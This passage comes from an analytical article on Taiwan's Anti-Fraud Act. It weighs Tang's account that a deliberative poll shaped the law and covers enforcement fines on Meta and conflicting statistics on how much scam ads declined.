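The High Court case shows why such claims may remain difficult. The victim had seen an ad on YouTube in March 2023, before the securities amendment took effect, and later lost about NT$3.2 million to scammers who made contact through LINE. The victim sued Google's Taiwan branch under general consumer and civil law. The court rejected the claim, partly because the ad had disappeared and the victim could not prove what it had shown. It also found the causal link too weak, since almost two months had passed between the ad and the first payment. The Anti-Fraud Act requires platforms to keep records, which may help victims prove what an ad showed, but they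 must still show that their losses came from believing it.

A platform that ignores a removal notice faces a fine of NT$500,000 to NT$10 million, or NT$2.5 million to NT$100 million in serious cases. Failing to verify advertisers or disclose the required information carries lower fines, up to NT$25 million. For serious failures to remove ads or suspend accounts, MODA can convene a panel of experts and order internet providers to restrict the platform's traffic. If the platform still does not comply, MODA can have it blocked. The Act left the cabinet to decide when these powers over traffic would take effect, while some other provisions took effect on promulgation.

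### Tang's account of the Act's origins

In later talks, Tang traced the law directly to the poll. Tang said one group proposed digital signatures for ads, with unsigned ads labelled as probable scams. Another wanted a platform that carried a scam ad to pay the victim's full loss. Tang has also credited participants with the idea of slowing connections to a platform's videos to pressure the company without censoring anyone. In another account, Tang said all three ideas passed a final vote, that more than 85 per cent of participants were happy with the bundle and the others could live with it, and that it became law "only two months after" the assembly.

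The table compares the Act with Tang's bundle, the published survey and the rules that already existed in 2023.

| Provision of the Act | In Tang's bundle | Nearest survey item | Rule or practice in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification of advertisers and payers | Yes, by digital signature | None on advertisers | Regulator discussed verifying investment ads with Meta and Google |
| Disclosure of deepfakes in ads | No | Labels on AI-generated content | Ban on investment ads impersonating famous people |
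| Removal of scam ads on notice | No | None on removing ads | 24-hour deadline for investment ads |
| Suspension of scam advertisers | No | Suspension of users who seriously violate standards | None known |
| Joint liability | Yes, for the full loss | Platforms' primary responsibility for information integrity | Probably, for investment ads |
| Fines for platforms | No | Heavy fines for misusing AI | NT$120,000 per violation for investment ads |
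| Restriction of traffic | Yes | None on traffic | None known |

MODA's published results include no vote on this bundle or on any of its three parts. The 85 per cent figure may come from the questions on platforms' responsibility and heavy fines, where support ended close to that level. MODA also does not report asking the remaining participants whether they could live with the result. The two months roughly match the time until the cabinet's approval, but the legislature took almost four months.

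The Act is also milder than the bundle. Digital signatures are optional, and a platform is not jointly liable if it promptly removes a scam ad, informs the police and suspends the advertiser.

MODA made a smaller claim at the time. Its report has a heading about advocating legislation "based on Public Feedback", but under it MODA wrote only that the feedback "aligns with" the draft, and elsewhere it used the word "correspond". MODA listed only two matching provisions, the ban on fraudulent content in ads and the disclosure of deepfakes. If participants had just voted for joint liability and traffic restrictions, MODA would have had good reason to report it, and Tang's meeting with Meta and Google would have been an obvious time to raise both ideas.

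Still, the groups may have proposed them. The organisers wrote the survey before the groups met, so it could not include ideas first suggested in the discussion. MODA's report summarises 44 conversations in a few pages, so a proposal from one or two groups might appear only in the transcripts. As minister, Tang could also have passed a suggestion to the bill's drafters without leaving a public record. The mention of digital signatures on 17 April is some evidence that Tang already connected them with the poll. The transcripts could confirm that the groups proposed these measures, but if all participants had voted on them, the vote should have appeared in the results.

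The poll's possible influence also differs by provision. Removal on notice, advertiser verification and probably joint liability had already come up in 2023 for investment ads, so the poll could at most have encouraged the government to extend them to all ads. Traffic restriction is more likely to have begun in a discussion group, since no earlier Taiwanese version is known, but the only evidence that it did is Tang's later account. The poll is evidence of public support for deepfake disclosure. Participants strongly favoured labels on AI-generated content, and Tang asked the companies for them three weeks before the cabinet approved the bill.

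The government also had reasons to act without the poll. Fraud was rising, and others were calling for similar rules. Two days before the meeting with the companies, Lo (2024), a director of an institute of financial and economic law, wrote in the *Taipei Times* to urge Taiwan's parties to follow European and British law on platforms and online fraud. The timing alone does not show that the poll led to the law.

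Most plausibly, the poll lent public backing to a bill already in preparation. That backing could have been valuable because the government's 2022 attempt to regulate platforms had collapsed over free speech concerns. Tang could answer those concerns by pointing to a representative group that favoured strict duties for platforms, although the group had not considered most of the bill's provisions.

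## Enforcement of the Act and its effect on scam ads

### Putting the rules into practice

The four companies that MODA designated in September 2024 run six platforms between them: Google, YouTube, LINE, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The detailed rules took effect on 30 November 2024, according to MODA's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024). The duty to verify advertisers began a month later.

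In 2025 the companies filed their fraud prevention plans. Huang Yen-nun, Tang's successor as minister, said they had to publish transparency reports by the end of the year, the Taipei Times reported. TikTok had applied to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan, but several agencies were still reviewing the application because of the company's ties to China.

The 24-hour deadline for removing an ad starts with an official notice, so officials first have to find the ads. The public helps by reporting them on a website, which MODA was still testing internally in August 2024 (MODA, 2024). By July 2026 people had sent in more than a million reports, and the authorities had got more than 500,000 ads and messages taken down, according to MODA's *United Against Fraud*. Each removal cost about NT$111 (US$3.40), the minister said in the Central News Agency's *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬 下架成本降至每件111元* (2026).

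MODA also searches for suspicious ads itself. It commissioned the National Institute of Cyber Security to build software that extracts keywords typical of fraud and mines data for such ads, according to MODA's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Will Use AI Techniques to Increase Detection Rates*.

### Fines on Meta

In May 2025 MODA fined Meta NT$1 million (about US$33,000) because two Facebook ads did not disclose who had placed and paid for them. It was the first penalty on a company under the Act. The Taipei Times reports the fine as NT$500,000 per ad. MODA's English announcement, *Ministry of Digital Affairs Imposes Legal Sanctions on Meta*, gives NT$50,000, which is almost certainly a misprint.

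The day before, the opposition legislator Hung Meng-kai had accused the ministry of delaying action on fraud complaints. Huang replied that the police had not passed on the cases until 1 May. He said MODA fined Meta for only two ads because Facebook had removed the others within 24 hours of being notified.

More fines followed. In June the Ministry of the Interior sent MODA 23 new cases of incomplete disclosure, according to Focus Taiwan's *Meta facing 2nd fine in Taiwan for anti-fraud ad disclosure failures* (2025). That summer the Taipei city government twice reported that Meta had missed the 24-hour deadline, and MODA fined the company another NT$2.5 million. Meta blamed the city's paper notices, saying its staff had to retype long web addresses and confused characters such as 1 and a lower-case L. MODA told Meta to handle paper notices faster. It also let every local government report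 ads electronically.

By then Meta's fines totalled NT$18.5 million, so NT$15 million must have come from penalties between the first fine and the Taipei case. In December 2025 Reuters described internal Meta documents in an investigation that Carrier Management republished. Meta's staff estimated that, before the new rules, about 18 per cent of its advertising in Taiwan, worth US$342 million a year, broke at least one of the company's rules on false advertising or banned products. At that rate, such ads would have brought in as much as the whole year's fines in about 15 hours.

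The threat of fines probably had more effect. Meta staff wrote that regulators had warned of a US$180,000 fine for every unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that fines for not complying would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, and that leaving the market would be cheaper. Meta then rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline. Per ad, MODA's first fine was less than a tenth of the threatened amount.

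The government used its blocking power on 4 December 2025, when it cut off access to Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app that had refused to meet government security requirements. By July 2026 scam cases on the app were down 80 per cent from a year earlier, according to Lu (2026) in *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅*. Blocking the app was a much blunter measure than the gradual slowing of traffic that Tang has credited to the poll.

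### The victims' lawsuit

In September 2025 the Taiwan Civic Anti-Fraud Association announced that it was helping eight victims of scam ads on Facebook sue Meta, the first such suit against the company in Taiwan. The Taipei Times reported that the plaintiffs had lost NT$58.37 million and were seeking a fifth of that, NT$11.67 million (about US$386,000). They based their claims on the Anti-Fraud Act and on consumer, fair trade and civil law.

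One plaintiff saw an ad for a book giveaway that seemed to come from Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD. He downloaded a fake investment app and lost more than US$730,000 after the scammers lent him money to win his trust. Meta could argue, as Google did successfully in the earlier High Court case, that too much happened between the ad and the payments. To use the Act's rule on joint liability, the plaintiffs would also have to show that Meta neglected its duties once it knew about the ads. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

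Opposition legislators want to make such claims easier. In September 2026 Lai Shih-pao and others accused Meta of hiding behind a subsidiary and proposed amending the Act to make platforms open a Taiwanese branch that shares their liability, according to SET News's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. They also complained that fines averaged only NT$31,000 per case. MODA's first penalty was NT$500,000 per ad, so the legislators must have divided the fines by a much larger number of cases.

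### Did scam ads fall by 94 per cent?

MODA told Reuters that stricter rules had cut the rate of investment scam ads by 96 per cent and impersonation ads by 94 per cent over the past year. Tang claimed more broadly in Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation* that "there are no deep fake ads anymore" on Taiwanese Facebook or YouTube. Tang has also said that deepfake scams fell by more than 94 per cent and that the problem is close to solved.

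Tang's figure closely matches MODA's for impersonation ads. Both measure how often scam ads appear, while police statistics count the victims who come forward and the money they report losing. The number of ads is an imperfect guide to those losses, because an ad seen by 100,000 people might fool nobody and another might cost a couple their savings. Scammers can also use phone calls or ordinary posts instead of ads.

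It is unclear how MODA calculated its percentages. It gave Reuters no starting or final numbers, and did not say whether the "rate" was a share of all ads, a share of those it scanned or something else. If the figures came from its keyword software, scammers could avoid being counted by changing the wording of their ads.

Meta's conduct in Japan shows another way such a count can mislead. Japanese regulators judged the company by searching its public ad library. According to the documents, Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found. This removed real scams, but it also made the search results look cleaner than the platform as a whole. Meta planned to use the method in other countries. Reuters does not name Taiwan as one of them, so there is no evidence that the method affected MODA's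 figures.

Other counts of scam ads are inconclusive. Taiwan's financial regulator, working with Meta and Google, recorded 23,330 reports of scam ads in the first five months of 2025, up 7.1 per cent on the same period of 2024, according to the financial news site Anue. Verification was already compulsory by then. The increase may reflect a more thorough search, but it is hard to reconcile with a collapse in investment ads early in 2025.

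In mid-2025, Meta reported removing 1.6 million scam ads in Taiwan since 2024 (Campaign Asia, *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues*). The total reached 7.8 million by December (Yang, 2025, *Meta removed 7.8 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan*) and 10.9 million by mid-July 2026 (MODA, *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*). Meta therefore removed about 6.2 million ads in the second half of 2025 and 3.1 million in the next six and a half months. The slowdown may mean that scammers were submitting fewer ads, or that Meta was catching fewer of them. Scammers were still submitting ads in very large numbers two years after the Act passed.

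### Police figures on cases and losses

The table lists the claims about ads alongside police data on fraud. The police figures compare July 2026 with August 2024, the month after the Act took effect.

| Measure | Who counted | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scam ads, over about a year to late 2025 | MODA | −96 |
| Impersonation ads, over the same period | MODA | −94 |
| Scam ads immediately after verification | Meta | up to −29 |
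| Reported scam ads, January to May 2025 against a year earlier | Financial regulator | +7.1 |
| Investment scam cases per month | Police | −83 |
| Money lost to investment scams per month | Police | −89 |
| All online and telephone fraud cases per month | Police | −43 |
| Money lost to all such fraud per month | Police | −71 |
| Money lost to shopping scams per month | Police | +733 |

The investment figures are the most relevant to the Act, because these scams depended heavily on ads. In July 2024, 97.9 per cent of investment scam victims had met the scam through an ad on Meta's platforms and 2.1 per cent through one on Google, according to the Ministry of the Interior. (The shares add up to 100 per cent, so the ministry may have left out victims who had not seen an ad.)

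TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025) reports that investment scams fell by about 52 per cent, from 186 cases a day in December 2024 to 90 by early March 2025, just after verification began. Other scams fell by only about 20 per cent, from 314 cases a day to 250. Something was reducing investment scams in particular, and the timing also makes the new rules on ads a plausible cause.

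However, banks were tightening their controls in the same months. A new electronic system let them freeze a suspicious account within 10 to 30 minutes of a police alert. Monthly losses fell from NT$12.4 billion in December 2024 to NT$6.1 billion in February 2025, which Anue attributed to the faster alerts. Bank staff also question customers before unusual transfers. Investment scams involve large payments, so these measures could have reduced them more than other kinds of fraud even if the number of ads had stayed the same.

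Fraud also declined in areas the advertising rules do not cover. Focus Taiwan's *Phone, text scam attempts fall 36.97% year-on-year in Taiwan* (2026) reports that scam calls and texts fell by 37 per cent in 2025, based on data from the caller ID app Whoscall.

Monthly losses also fluctuated, climbing back to NT$8.9 billion in June 2025 and then falling to NT$4.7 billion in June 2026, according to SET News's *最新打詐成果曝光！6月財損狂降47% 刑事局跨域「聯防阻詐5.5億」* (2026). Over all of 2025, victims lost more than NT$89.3 billion (about US$2.8 billion), according to police statistics quoted by ETtoday. Police in Taichung reported in November 2026 that losses there had fallen by 44 per cent in a year but that investment scams had recently begun to rise again.

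Some scammers seem to have switched to ordinary social media posts, which avoid advertiser verification because they are not paid ads. The shopping scams in the last row of the table use such posts and simple one-page shops to offer cheap fruit, food or electronics. They account for only about 9 per cent of losses but reach many people. Meta suspended more than 7,900 users of its Threads app over such offers between June and late August 2026, according to King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026).

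### What Meta's tests found

Meta had better data on verification than MODA, because it could see the ads and the accounts behind them. In its tests, compulsory verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29 per cent in Taiwan and Singapore, which also requires verification. Unverified advertisers in Taiwan had produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones.

The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz ran into the restriction in November 2025, when he bought test ads promising a return of 10 per cent a week. The ads appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, but Meta's system would not let him choose Taiwan or Singapore. The test shows that verification stops the easiest kind of scam ad, though a scammer with a willing local company could still get through. Meta found an advertising firm in the Taiwanese city of Tainan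 publishing large numbers of ads that impersonated investment experts, and information from Meta helped prosecutors break up the group.

Much of the harm that Taiwan avoided moved to other countries. Many scammers aim an ad at several countries, and when Meta blocked an unverified ad in Taiwan, its system showed the ad more often in the others. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue moved to those countries and "this would go for harm as well". Staff concluded that verification in one country would mostly move scams elsewhere unless Meta enforced it worldwide.

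Meta considered verifying advertisers worldwide. Staff estimated that this would cost about US$2 billion and could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8 per cent. They planned to announce it in the first half of 2025, then postponed and finally cancelled the announcement.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best with other, more effective tools. He denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He said that verified advertisers now supplied 70 per cent of Meta's revenue and that user reports of scams had halved in a year. Stone also defended the searches in Japan, saying that deleting an ad from the library also removes it from the platform.

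### Reconciling 29 and 94 per cent

Both figures could be right. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification alone on scam ads in general. MODA measured two kinds of scam ad over about a year, in which Taiwan also introduced fines, removal deadlines, automated scanning and public reporting. If both had counted the same ads, verification would have left 71 of every 100, and a total fall of 94 per cent would have left 6. The other measures would then have had to eliminate 65 of the remaining 71, or about 92 per cent. That would be a large effect, but it is possible if scammers gave up on Taiwanese ads or moved to ordinary posts.

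Some of the improvement may also have begun before the Act. In late May 2024 MODA opened a mailbox where public figures could report ads that used their likeness. By the end of August, 44 had joined, and some said impersonation was coming under control.

Neither percentage measures the poll's effect, which would require knowing what rules Taiwan would have adopted without it. The Meta documents suggest that Taiwan could have required platforms to verify all advertisers anyway. According to Reuters, a 2023 law already required them to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and regulators agreed, but the company still failed to satisfy them. In 2024, the frustrated regulators demanded that platforms verify every advertiser. This explains the extension to all ads without relying on a public recommendation, although the poll may still have made the extension easier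 to defend.

### The example abroad

Tang had said MODA aimed to hold two assemblies a year. It is unclear whether the ministry continued at that rate after Tang left office in May 2024. In the ministry's published accounts of enforcement, the public's main role is to report suspicious ads.

Other governments are considering similar rules on advertisers, but this is weak evidence that they are following Taiwan. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam ads, including ones that used AI to impersonate public figures. It suggested verifying advertisers as one remedy, according to ifeng Tech's *数百万条诈骗广告累计数十亿次展示，欧盟初步认定Meta违规* (2026). Google had announced in 2020 that it would verify advertisers worldwide, so the Commission could have suggested this without Taiwan's example.

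The law and the poll can also attract attention separately. Melbourne Asia Review presented the Act to foreign readers as a defence against false information and quoted Tang on its success, but did not mention the poll. The developers of Stanford's platform used the poll in their 2026 paper to study how software can moderate a discussion, which does not depend on what happened to scam ads.
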